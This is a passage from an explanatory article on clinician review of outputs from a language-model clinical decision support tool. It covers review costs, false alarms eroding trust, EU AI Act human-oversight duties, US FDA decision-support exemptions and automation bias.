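The clinician's final reading is much less efficient. Spending one minute on each of the 8,746 released outputs would take 146 hours and catch about 29 errors, or one every five hours. In the worst case, it would catch none. In the same time, the clinician could spend five minutes checking each output in the most potentially harmful fifth against the record. If most of the dangerous errors are in that fifth, this would probably prevent more harm than skimming everything.

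False alarms waste clinicians' time and can also make them trust a tool less. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated software in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Only a minority of the software's responses were unsuitable, but clinicians said that seeing them reduced their confidence in the tool, and they ignored many of its useful recommendations.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

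A hospital may have to keep a person involved even where calculations favour automatic release. Boie and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

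In the United States, some decision-support software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support.

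Making doctors aware of automation bias probably won't be enough, since trained physicians in the earlier trial still followed the model's errors. Showing them the basis for a recommendation should help more if they can check it quickly, for example by comparing the patient's latest kidney test with the maximum dose in a drug reference displayed beside it.
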